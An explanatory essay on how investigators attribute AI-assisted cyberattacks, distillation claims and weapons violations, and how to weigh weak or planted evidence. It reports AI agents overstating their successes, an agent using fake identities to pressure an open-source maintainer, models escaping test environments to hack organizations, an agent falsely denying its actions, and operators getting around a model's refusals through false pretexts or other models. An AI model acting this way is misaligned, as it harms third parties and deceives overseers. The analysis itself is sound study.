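The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its findings show why the damage alone may not reveal AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. A human could have broken in through the same unprotected entry point with the same software.

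The NCSC says that AI agents work faster than human attackers, search more exhaustively and learn immediately from failure. This makes them noisy and, for now, easy to detect. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* also describes telltale bursts of activity. A burst alone is weak evidence of AI, since ordinary scanning software sends requests quickly too. A stronger sign would be an intruder that met an unexpected obstacle, changed its approach within seconds, and did this on many systems at once.

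Victims can detect such behavior only if they have kept detailed records. The NCSC therefore recommends comprehensive logging, along with bait such as fake credentials in places that no legitimate user would visit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The bait can reveal an intruder but doesn't show whether it is an AI agent. The NCSC also warns that future tools may be quieter, so a quiet attack would not prove that humans carried it out.

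The most direct evidence so far comes from the attackers' own computers. The security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted Artex (*Inside ARTEX*, 2026). Ten were so badly configured that researchers could read their entire databases (IT-Online, *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, 2026). The databases recorded the operators' instructions, their choice of models and the steps the agents took.

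In one campaign against cryptocurrency targets, the operator set 292 objectives. The agents then exchanged 400,791 messages without further instructions, nearly 1,400 per objective. This is strong evidence that AI chose most of the steps. But other attackers may use Artex differently, because the ten databases represent only 0.4% of the systems found and belonged to careless operators.

The agents' records of what they had achieved were also unreliable. The agents sometimes reported stealing cryptocurrency when a server had only returned a successful response, and the campaign earned nothing. Investigators can use an agent's log to show what the agent attempted, but they need the victim's records to confirm what it did.

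### What Anthropic saw of a spying campaign in 2025

A company that provides an AI model can see evidence that a victim can't. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that was using Claude Code, its AI programming tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attempts against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002.

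The company could read the operators' instructions, including their false claim to be security workers running defensive tests. It could also follow Claude as it searched networks, tried stolen passwords, sorted data and wrote notes on its progress. Claude took in far more data than it produced, which suggested that it was analyzing stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Part of the evidence was that the operation, at its peak, made thousands of requests at a sustained rate of several per second, which is faster than anyone could type them.

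The report gives two examples of how the work was divided. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. In the other, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. People therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the time in these examples, mostly below the 10% to 20% of "total effort" that Anthropic gives for the whole campaign. Anthropic doesn't define effort, so its percentages are better read as a rough judgment than a measurement. The research firm Forrester, in *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act*, judged that the attack was not quite autonomous because people still gave directions at critical points.

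This is unusually good evidence that AI carried out the intrusions. But Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, so its account would omit any work the group did with other models. Claude's reports also included passwords that didn't work and public information described as secret discoveries, so the confirmed break-ins are more reliable evidence than Claude's reports of what it achieved.

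There is much less public evidence about who sponsored the attack. Anthropic described the stages of the attack and the types of software involved, but it did not name the victims or explain why it believed the group was Chinese or worked for a state. It also did not publish indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as server addresses and file signatures, that defenders search for in their own systems).

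Security researchers soon asked for these details. With the server addresses, another company might have found the same intruders in its own logs and confirmed part of the account. The group mostly used common open-source tools, so the general description gave outsiders little to search for.

Anthropic may have had good reasons not to publish its evidence, which could have exposed victims or shown the attackers how it had detected them. It says it shared information with the authorities and affected organizations. But it has a commercial interest in the story, and its report recommends using AI for cyber defense. A government that received the underlying records could judge the attribution to China, while the public largely has to trust Anthropic.

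### Attacks where no provider has the full record

Anyone with enough computing power can run an open model, because its developer has published the numbers that make it work. If attackers run one on their own machines, no provider has a log of their instructions. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models, and has seen attackers buy access to models from illegal resellers, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. When attackers go through a reseller, the provider may have a log, but the account in it belongs to the reseller.

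Investigators of a campaign against South Korean banks in September and October 2026 were lucky that the attacker had left files open to the public. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes how the company traced the attacks to the internet address where those files were stored. One of the files led to a second server, which contained saved AI sessions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*.

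The files showed that Artex had relied mainly on a model from DeepSeek. The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks* reports that the attacker had probably accessed it through a reseller or a similar service. Other sessions ran in Claude Code but used models from Zhipu AI and xAI, so the name of the software did not identify the model. Clubic's *Il utilisait l'IA pour pirater des banques* notes that the files also couldn't show how much of the hacking the AI had done by itself.

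CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money. It based this on the Chinese-language instructions and the use of Artex, a tool made by a Chinese developer. The second reason is weak because Artex was freely available, and the FBI's list of users includes both Chinese spies and a South Korean gang accused of attacking more than 90 organizations. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that Microsoft blamed a group aligned with the Chinese state for another campaign that used Artex.

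The files also contained a better clue, a session in which the user had asked for a résumé presenting the campaign's results and supplied personal details for it. The same Telegram username appeared in sessions about other targets. CrowdStrike thought the details probably belonged to the attacker but said it could not prove this. A man who answered the listed phone number said he knew nothing about the matter, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. Police would need records from the phone company or the computer itself to know whether he was lying or someone else had used his details.

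Even a cautious provider may see only the beginning of an attack. In one of the databases Check Point examined, the operator first used Anthropic's Opus 5.5, which refused some requests, then switched to more permissive Chinese models. Anthropic's logs could show what the operator intended at first, but not what the other models did later.

### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

Provider logs are also the main evidence in a dispute between American and Chinese AI companies over distillation. To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions and trains another model on its answers. Developers often do this legitimately, with their own models or with permission. American companies say that Chinese rivals have distilled their models on a huge scale through fraudulent accounts, which breaks the American companies' terms of service.

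The most specific public figures come from Anthropic, which said in February 2026 that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Mahmood (2026) told a congressional committee in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* that Anthropic attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese company MiniMax. Mahmood works on AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump. OpenAI told the same committee that DeepSeek and others had copied its models, and Google and xAI have made similar accusations.

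In April, the White House backed the companies. In a memo, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused foreign entities, "primarily in China", of industrial-scale copying, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He said that the copies could not match all the originals' abilities, but that their makers could remove safety features and sell the models more cheaply.

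Anthropic's logs can show that the exchanges behind these accusations took place. The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy honest customer could reach, so the case depends on signs that the accounts were working together. To connect the accounts to a company, a provider could compare payment details, network addresses and the timing of requests. Mahmood's testimony repeats Anthropic's totals but does not include such records.

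The logs also can't show what happened to the answers. Millions of carefully chosen questions are a good reason to suspect distillation, but direct proof would have to come from the other company's training data, code or staff. To prove that the Chinese state sponsored the copying, the United States would need evidence that officials directed or supported it. Mahmood describes a "state-backed campaign", but his clearest example of contact with Chinese intelligence is a former Google engineer convicted of a different offense, stealing documents.

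As further evidence, Mahmood notes that one of DeepSeek's models often identified itself as ChatGPT, and that a House committee concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation. He also argues that Chinese models could hardly have stayed so consistently about seven months behind American ones unless their developers were copying. This last argument is weak, because published research, imported chips and the movement of engineers could also produce a steady gap.

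DeepSeek's researchers have another explanation for the resemblance, which they gave to the referees of a 2025 paper in *Nature*. They said the R1 model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but its underlying model had learned from the web, which already contained AI-generated text. This could explain why a model sometimes calls itself ChatGPT. It does not address Anthropic's later accusation about 24,000 accounts. An independent auditor could test that accusation by examining the accounts and MiniMax's training records together.

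### The strike on a school in Minab

It is hard for Iran to prove what caused a 2026 missile strike on a school in Minab, because its opponents hold most of the records. During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February, the US military used Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at the school, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

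Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

These explanations overlap. If the military's data wrongly described the building, a person working without AI might have made the same mistake. If the software recommended the target or failed to display a warning, AI contributed more directly. An officer might also have noticed the error but trusted the system too much to check. The pace of more than one target every 90 seconds makes hurried decisions plausible, but many teams could have been reviewing targets at once.

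To choose between these explanations, investigators would need the date of the intelligence, the system's output, any warnings, and a record of who approved the strike and how long they took. They would also have to ask whether officers would have chosen the same target without AI. Investigators can't learn any of this from photographs of the ruins, though the photographs can help them identify the weapon.

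Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). A provider may therefore know much less about how a military customer uses its model than Anthropic knew about the spying campaign. Human approval also doesn't rule out AI as a cause, since the human may have relied on the AI's recommendation.

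Palantir's statement is weak evidence either way until investigators can see the records. The lack of published evidence against the software could mean that the software was blameless or that the Pentagon has kept the evidence secret. The delay justifies demands for disclosure but does not prove that AI caused the strike.

### Tracing an engineered pathogen

Biological attacks raise a similar question about AI's role, even though laboratories can learn a lot from the pathogen. Scientists can compare its genome with known samples to look for signs of engineering, identify close relatives and sometimes narrow down the laboratories it could have come from. After someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI used rare genetic variants to connect the spores to a flask at a US Army laboratory. But a National Research Council panel concluded in 2011 that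 the science alone could not definitively establish where they came from.

None of these methods shows whether AI helped. A scientist could design the same genetic change using AI, published papers or personal expertise. To establish AI's role, investigators would need evidence such as saved conversations with a model, files from a design program or testimony from someone who took part.

### An order, negligence or the agent's own conduct

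When an autonomous agent causes harm, investigators may identify its owner and still not know why it acted as it did. A person may have ordered the harm. The operator may have been negligent, for example by giving the agent access it didn't need and failing to monitor it. Or the agent may have taken a harmful step that nobody asked for. More than one of these can be true of the same incident.

The operator of the cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point studied ordered the attack and set its objective, but the agents chose nearly all the steps. Investigators therefore shouldn't treat a lack of detailed commands as evidence that an attack was an accident. They should give more weight to the initial objective and to whether the operator checked on progress and tried to profit from the results.

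A UK government test in July 2026 is a better example of an agent's own conduct. According to its *Incident Report*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents when its staff noticed unusual data transfers. Some of the agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations without permission. In the worst case, one agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the person in charge into accepting the code, but that person refused. The legal news site Out-Law quotes the institute as calling the deception "unprompted" and saying it was not aware of any real-world harm.

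If that account is right, nobody ordered the deception. But the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and disabled some of their safety filters, so the test may still have been negligent. To decide that, investigators would have to ask what the staff knew about the risk, whether safer conditions would have served the same purpose, and how quickly anyone could have stopped the agents. The same questions apply to the Medicare breach, where OpenAI's agent lacked its usual safeguards.

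Warnings make negligence easier to prove. Within days of the British incident, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had caused security incidents. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the models had left their test environments and hacked several organizations. In response, the NCSC's technology chief called for strong safeguards and real-time oversight. A developer that ran a similar test a year later without these precautions would find it much harder to argue that the outcome was unforeseeable.

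States could face the same argument. Herpig lists lacking or losing control of a cyber operation as one of seven signs that a state has acted irresponsibly. A government that released an AI agent to spy on a power company could therefore be at fault if the agent caused a blackout, even if officials never wanted one. The accident would also violate a red line against AI-caused blackouts, but not one that covered only intentional attacks.

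To tell these explanations apart, investigators need the agent's instructions, its permissions and a complete record of its actions. An agent's own account can't replace that record, since OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied what it had done. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the NCSC advises organizations to keep transcripts of what their agents do and separate records of network traffic and access, and to make the logs unalterable where possible. If the transcript and the network records don't match, investigators know where to look. If an operator kept neither, it may be impossible to prove that the operator ordered the action, but the failure to keep records is some evidence of negligence.

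## How should investigators weigh weak and possibly staged evidence?

Suppose the rival state never gets into the unexplained building. Its investigators have a thermal image of busy cooling units, a gap in their chip count and a secondhand story from an engineer, each of which could have an innocent explanation. They can work out how much suspicion the evidence justifies together by using Bayes' rule, a probability formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives.

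The idea is that a sign should raise suspicion only if it is more common in real violations than in innocent cases. How high the suspicion ends up also depends on where it started:

chance of a violation, given the sign = (V × S) ÷ (V × S + (1 − V) × F)

V is the suspicion before the sign appeared, S is the share of real violations that show the sign, and F, the false-alarm rate, is the share of innocent cases that show it.

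Suppose the rival initially sees a 5% chance that a building hides a violation, and the sign appears in 70% of real violations and 10% of innocent cases. Out of 1,000 such buildings, 50 would hide violations, and 35 of those would show the sign. Of the 950 innocent buildings, 95 would also show it. So 35 of the 130 buildings with the sign, or about 27%, would hide violations. A building with the sign is therefore still probably innocent, even though the sign is seven times as common in buildings that hide violations.

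A second sign of the same strength raises the figure to about 72% if the two signs are independent. Here, independent means that if one sign is misleading, the other is no more likely to be.

| Suspicion at the start | After one sign | After two independent signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 33% |
| 5% | 27% | 72% |
| 20% | 64% | 92% |

The starting figure is the easiest part to dispute. An ally of the suspected state might start at 1% and an old enemy at 20%, and after seeing the same two signs they would still disagree about whether a violation was likely, though neither would be reasoning badly. It therefore helps if investigators report the strength of a sign ("about seven times as common in violations") separately from their conclusion, so that others can apply it to their own starting figure. The inputs are rough judgments, so Rid and Buchanan's warning about false precision applies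 here too.

### Signs that share the same error

If two newspapers describe the same satellite image, the second article adds almost no evidence, because a building that led to one article would probably have led to the other whether or not it broke the rule. Suppose that once the first article has appeared, the second follows in 95% of violations and 90% of innocent cases. The second article then raises the probability of a violation from 27% to only 28%.

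Many pairs of signs fall in between. If the second sign appears in 70% of violations, but in half of the innocent cases that showed the first, the suspicion rises to 34%. To judge where a pair falls, investigators can ask what single mistake or innocent cause would produce both signs. For example, a bitcoin mine would produce both a hot roof and a high electricity bill, so the two shouldn't be counted as independent evidence. A shipping record and an engineer's testimony are less likely to be wrong for the same reason, unless the engineer learned about the shipment from that record.

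### False alarms in a large search

The 5% in the example is for a rival that already had some reason to suspect this building. A search that starts from a list of sites is much harder. Suppose inspectors screen 2,000 sites, one of which is a real violation, with a test that catches 70% of real violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. They should expect about 20 false alarms, and a flagged site has only about a 3% chance of being the real violation.

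A list of 2,000 sites is realistic. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably an undercount, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. The estimate for sites above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000, so the same test would produce 100 to 300 false alarms.

Smaller sites also give weaker signs. According to the same paper, only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. If every 10 MW data center had one, seeing a tower on a building of that size would multiply the odds that it contains a data center by about 33. A 100 kW data center may have only packaged air-conditioning units, and because 43% of US commercial buildings have these, seeing them would multiply the odds by 2.3 at most.

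Inspectors can remove most false alarms with a second, independent test. If it performs as well as the first, only about 0.2 innocent sites on average would fail both, and a site that failed both would have roughly a 71% chance of being the real violation. But requiring a site to fail both tests would raise the chance of missing the real violation to about half. Visiting every site that failed the first test would avoid these extra misses, but would take about three years at seven inspections a year, the number Washington wanted in the 1963 test-ban talks.

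### Detection over several years

A modest chance of detection can add up. If investigators have a 30% chance of finding a hidden site each year, and the years are independent, their chance of finding it within three years is:

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 66%

Results from different years may not be independent. Suppose the 30% means that satellites can recognize three in ten hidden sites, and the other seven look like ordinary warehouses. The first year's search would find those three, and repeating it would find nothing more. Investigators gain more by adding a different kind of search than by repeating one that has failed.

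Adding up chances of detection also works only for checks on the same violation. If inspectors have an 80% chance of catching an undeclared training run at a declared site but only a 30% chance of finding an undeclared site, the whole scheme has about a 30% chance of detecting a violation under Baker and colleagues' weakest-check rule.

Even with a 66% chance of detection, investigators may find the violation too late. If the 30% annual chance is spread evenly over the year, the chance of catching a 29-day training run while it is under way is about 3%. Most of the opportunity to detect it comes during the months or years of construction beforehand.

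### What finding nothing shows

A search that finds nothing should reduce suspicion, but how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that a site is hiding a violation. If its search would find 90% of violations, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.5%. If the target hides so well that the search would find only 10%, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. In the second case, the government has learned almost nothing and would be wrong to announce that the site is clean.

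If a sign raises suspicion when it appears, its absence has to lower it, so it would also be wrong to conclude that the suspect must be hiding something because nothing turned up. In the first example, 13% of buildings show the sign, and their chance of being violations rises from 5% to 27%. For the other 87%, it falls to about 1.7%. The average of these two results, weighted by how common each is, is the original 5%. An investigator who becomes more suspicious whether or not the sign appears has made an error, and no evidence could clear the suspect.

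Missing evidence can be incriminating if an honest party would normally have it. A data center with thousands of customers should have invoices and activity logs, so their absence is evidence against its operator. Investigators should say what they expect to find before they look, because afterward almost any gap can seem suspicious.

Some doubt will always remain. Daley warns in War on the Rocks that domestic opponents of an AI agreement can use that doubt to demand still more assurance.

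### Iraq's missing weapons

American intelligence agencies made several of these errors before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons program, had biological weapons, and probably had up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. Investigators searched the country after the war and found no such programs or stockpiles. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the official American review of the failure, calls these assessments "all wrong".

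The agencies had made the opposite mistake before. In November 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, then learned after the Gulf War that it had been much closer. The commission accepts that it was then reasonable to suspect another hidden program. But analysts came to presume that Iraq had the weapons. They began to require evidence that it did not, and some treated contradictory information as a sign of successful concealment.

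Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, most U.S. intelligence agencies thought Iraq wanted certain aluminum tubes for uranium centrifuges, and they gave much weight to the fact that the tubes could be used that way. Bayes' rule also required them to consider how likely Iraq was to buy such tubes for an innocent purpose. They already had evidence on this, because the tubes matched the dimensions and material of those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Iraq would have said so whether or not it was true, so the statement should not have changed their assessment. Postwar investigators concluded that the rocket program was the best explanation for the tubes.

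The evidence of mobile biological weapons facilities came almost entirely from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission noticed that the president's daily intelligence briefings could make a claim seem confirmed by repeating it, even when every report came from the same source. By the rule for shared errors, a hundred reports from Curveball were worth little more than one. Some officials had serious doubts about him before the war, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove questionable material from his speech to the UN. The speech also included claims from another informant, whom officials had discredited almost a year earlier.

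The evidence on Iraq's weapons seemed stronger in the British government's public dossier than in an earlier intelligence assessment. The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), by a Committee of Privy Counsellors chaired by Lord Butler, compares successive assessments. In March 2002, intelligence officials judged that Iraq had a chemical weapons program, "although there is very little intelligence relating to it". In September, the dossier stated as fact that Iraq had recently produced chemical and biological agents, and said it could deploy the weapons within 45 minutes. New intelligence had arrived in between, but the inquiry found that much of the British material was unreliable, according to RFE/RL (2004). The inquiry also found that the dossier had omitted warnings about the limits of the intelligence and should not have included the 45-minute claim so prominently.

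The Butler inquiry's glossary defines a weapons "capability" as the ability to produce weapons if required, which doesn't mean that anyone has produced them. The same distinction would be useful for AI, because a headline about a government's "capability" to break a compute limit could easily leave readers thinking the government had already broken it.

The American commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments. It also doubted that better spying would have settled the matter, since only a handful of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop weapons work and destroy stocks. But the agencies could have told policymakers how little evidence they had.

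### Olympic Destroyer and planted evidence

Curveball's story was false, but nobody had forged technical evidence to support it. In February 2018, a cyberattack disrupted computer systems at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, shortly before the opening ceremony. The attackers had disguised their malware, Olympic Destroyer, as the work of North Korean hackers.

Analysts at the security company Kaspersky explain on its research site, Securelist, how they exposed the disguise. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record called a Rich header in most of the programs they build, listing the tools used. The header in the part of Olympic Destroyer that erased files was identical to one in earlier software from the Lazarus Group, which investigators link to North Korea. According to Security Affairs, Kaspersky called this a "100% match" and said the header overlapped with no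 other file it knew of.

The analysts thought this was "too good to be true" and compared the header with the rest of the file. According to the header, the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, a toolset from the 1990s. But the file referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and it began with code that only the 2010 version produces. The attackers must have copied the header from a Lazarus file. The analysts then found another version of the program with a genuine header, apparently built soon after the attack on local hotels. They think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

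Bayes' rule shows why an exact match can be weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose Lazarus would leave this header in 70% of its attacks, and a match would occur by chance once in 10,000 cases. If investigators initially thought there was a 5% chance that Lazarus was responsible, the match would raise that probability to 99.7%. But if there is also a 5% chance that another attacker would plant the header, the match would raise it only to 42%. Investigators usually know how often a clue appears by accident, but find it harder to estimate how often someone would fake it. That estimate matters more when a clue is easy to copy and the forger has a reason to blame somebody else.

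Finding the forgery didn't reveal who had done it. It also didn't clear Lazarus, because suspicion should have returned to its earlier level once the clue was worthless. Other evidence was contradictory. SecurityWeek reported signs pointing to a hacking group widely believed to work for Russia, while another company's analysis of reused code found links to China. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published within a week of the attack, did not name a culprit and suggested that the odd mixture of clues might itself be deliberate.

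The US Justice Department did not announce charges against six officers of Russia's military intelligence agency over this and other attacks until October 2020. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the indictment also accuses the hackers of designing the code to look like Lazarus's work. An indictment does not prove guilt, but a government that had retaliated against North Korea in February 2018 would probably have punished the wrong country.

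Someone who wanted to wreck an AI agreement could fabricate evidence of a violation in the same way, for example by leaking a false plan for an oversized training run. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, predicts that AI will flood the world with disinformation and noise, making human sources more important. Curveball is a reason to be cautious about that conclusion. A better safeguard is to compare the suspicious item with something the forger could not easily control, as Kaspersky did. If a leaked plan describes 100,000 H100s at a particular site, investigators can check whether the site's substation could supply the roughly 100 MW the chips would need.

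### If hiding improves faster than detection

The chance of catching a hidden program also changes over time. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models this as a ten-year race between technologies that help a state build a nuclear weapon in secret and technologies that help others detect it. The first group includes 3D printing, simulation software and AI models that can replace scarce experts. The second includes thermal satellites and software that finds suspicious patterns in trade records.

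Each side has a score. Proliferators start at 20 and detectors at 50, and the chance of detection depends on the gap, which is the proliferators' score minus the detectors':

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The chance of discovery is 98% when detectors lead by 10 points, 55% when the scores are equal, and 12% when proliferators lead by 10. It never falls below 10%, because discovery is always possible.

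The proliferators' score rises smoothly toward a ceiling of 120, because companies develop most of the technology for their own reasons. The detectors' score rises in jumps, because governments have tended to upgrade monitoring after a crisis. The model assumes that ten states are capable of attempting a secret weapon and that each has a 0.5% chance of trying in a given year, which gives one attempt every 20 years on average. Allison and Herzog compare this with the two secret programs begun and exposed since 1991. Those give a similar rate, but any undiscovered programs would make the true rate higher.

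The results below are the chances of at least one undetected attempt in ten years. In the last two columns, states become up to four times as likely to try once proliferators are far ahead.

| Proliferators' technology doubles about every | Ordinary upgrades to detection | Large, early upgrades | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Large, early upgrades, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
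| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection works well in the first row and helps in the second. In the third, proliferators pull ahead so quickly that even large upgrades make little difference unless more states are tempted to try. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then gain more from controlling the technology or reducing states' reasons to want a bomb. They also find that making an upgrade two years earlier can help more than doubling its size.

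The paper presents the model as a way to organize thinking, and many of its numbers were chosen because they seemed plausible. Some results are fragile. The figure of under 1% depends on ending the analysis after ten years, because by the model's formulas proliferators would overtake the detectors about four months later unless another upgrade arrived. The paper says that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but its formula gives a reduction of only about 6% in the expected number of undetected attempts.

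A similar race could affect a limit on AI training. If better algorithms forced governments to lower the limit, a violator could break it with a smaller site. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls. In the earlier example, if the yearly chance of detection fell from 30% to 20% and then 10%, the chance of finding the site within three years would be about 50%, instead of the 66% it would be at a constant 30%.

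## How much proof is needed to declare a violation, and who decides?

Suppose two independent signs have raised the rival's suspicion of the unexplained building from 5% to 72%. Whether that is enough depends on what the rival wants to do about it. It is ample reason to ask for an explanation, but if the rival bombed every building it suspected this strongly, more than a quarter of them would contain no violation. An evidence standard is the strength of proof required for a particular conclusion or response, and it should be higher for bombing a building than for asking about it.

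### A rule for setting the standard

A government that responds to a suspected violation may harm an innocent party, and one that holds back may let a real violation succeed. The expected losses are:

expected loss from responding = chance of innocence × cost of a false accusation

expected loss from holding back = chance of a violation × cost of a missed violation

Responding is better when holding back has the larger expected loss. Because the two chances add up to 1, that happens when:

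chance of a violation > cost of a false accusation ÷ (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

The harm from a false accusation includes the harm from anything the accuser does because of it. If a wrongful strike would do nine times as much harm as a missed violation, the government needs to be 90% sure, since 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. If a wrongful request for talks would do a ninth as much harm as a missed violation, being 10% sure is enough. The legal scholar John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to criminal juries in 1968. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies a standard of 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%.

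Applied to a range of responses, the rule gives a ladder of proof. The cost ratios below are only illustrations.

| Response | Cost if the suspect is innocent, compared with a missed violation | Chance of a violation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Request for talks | One ninth | 10% |
| Challenge inspection | One quarter | 20% |
| Temporary pause of the suspected chips | Equal | 50% |
| Sanctions | 3 times | 75% |
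| Military force | 9 times | 90% |

Baker and colleagues suggest a similar order of responses to ambiguous signs. Inspectors could ask for clarification, investigate a specific point, use more intrusive checks for a narrow purpose, demand that some computing clusters be temporarily paused, or impose partial penalties.

The ladder can also reduce disagreement between governments that start with different suspicions. In the earlier example, after seeing the same two signs, the suspected state's ally put the probability of a violation at 33%, the rival at 72% and the old enemy at 92%. They would disagree about sanctions and force, but by these figures all three should support an inspection.

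The 92% probability that the old enemy committed a violation is above the threshold for force, but that threshold only compares a strike with doing nothing. If a missed violation counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful strike as a loss of 9, a strike has an expected loss of 0.08 × 9 = 0.72, against 0.92 for doing nothing. But if an inspection would show for certain whether there was a violation, and the delay would do a tenth as much harm as a miss if the violation were real, inspecting first has an expected loss of only about 0.92 × 0.1 = 0.09. A strike then makes sense only if the suspect refuses the inspection or there is no time for one.

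The threshold also rises if the response might not work. Bombing a data center achieves little once someone has copied the finished model elsewhere. If a strike had only a 50% chance of preventing the harm, the required probability would rise from 90% to about 95%.

### Can anyone measure these costs?

The harm done by a wrongful strike or a missed violation is hard to quantify, so the ratios in the table could be wrong. If each could be three times too high or too low, the threshold would be somewhere between 4% and 25% for talks, between 50% and 90% for sanctions, and between 75% and 96% for force. Even with errors that large, evidence that barely justifies talks would not justify bombing a site. But a government that was 80% sure could not tell from the rule whether to impose sanctions, use force or do neither.

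The objection is more serious when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. If a missed violation were 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful strike, a government would need only a 0.1% chance of a violation to justify attacking. In the earlier search of 2,000 sites, each flagged site had about a 3% chance of being the real violation, so this threshold would justify bombing all the flagged sites, including about 20 innocent ones.

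That conclusion overlooks that most violations would not lead to extinction, so the harm of extinction has to be multiplied by the chance that a missed violation would cause it. It also overlooks that a wrongful strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a catastrophic war. Both corrections raise the threshold, but people will disagree about how much, and better sensors won't settle that. The figures of three and seven inspections in the 1963 test-ban talks were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. As Daley notes in War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, no technical expert produced them.

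Governments therefore have good reason to agree on the ladder before any dispute arises, when neither side knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused. They should also consider how false accusations affect membership. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models developers who decide separately whether to join an agreement and whether to obey it. In this model, larger fines deter cheating but may discourage developers from joining, while fewer false sanctions encourage both joining and obeying.

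### Standards that courts and inspectors already use

Existing institutions rarely state their standards as percentages, but their wording differs in ways that fit the ladder fairly well.

| Decision | Evidence standard |
|---|---|
| International Court of Justice, charges of exceptional gravity | "Fully conclusive" evidence |
| International Court of Justice, failure to prevent or punish genocide | "A high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation" |
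| Chemical weapons investigators, naming those responsible | "Reasonable grounds to believe" |
| Nuclear agency's board, acting under a safeguards agreement | The agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" |
| US criminal case over exports | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| US civil case over exports | More likely than not |
| US trade blacklist (the Entity List) | "Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" |

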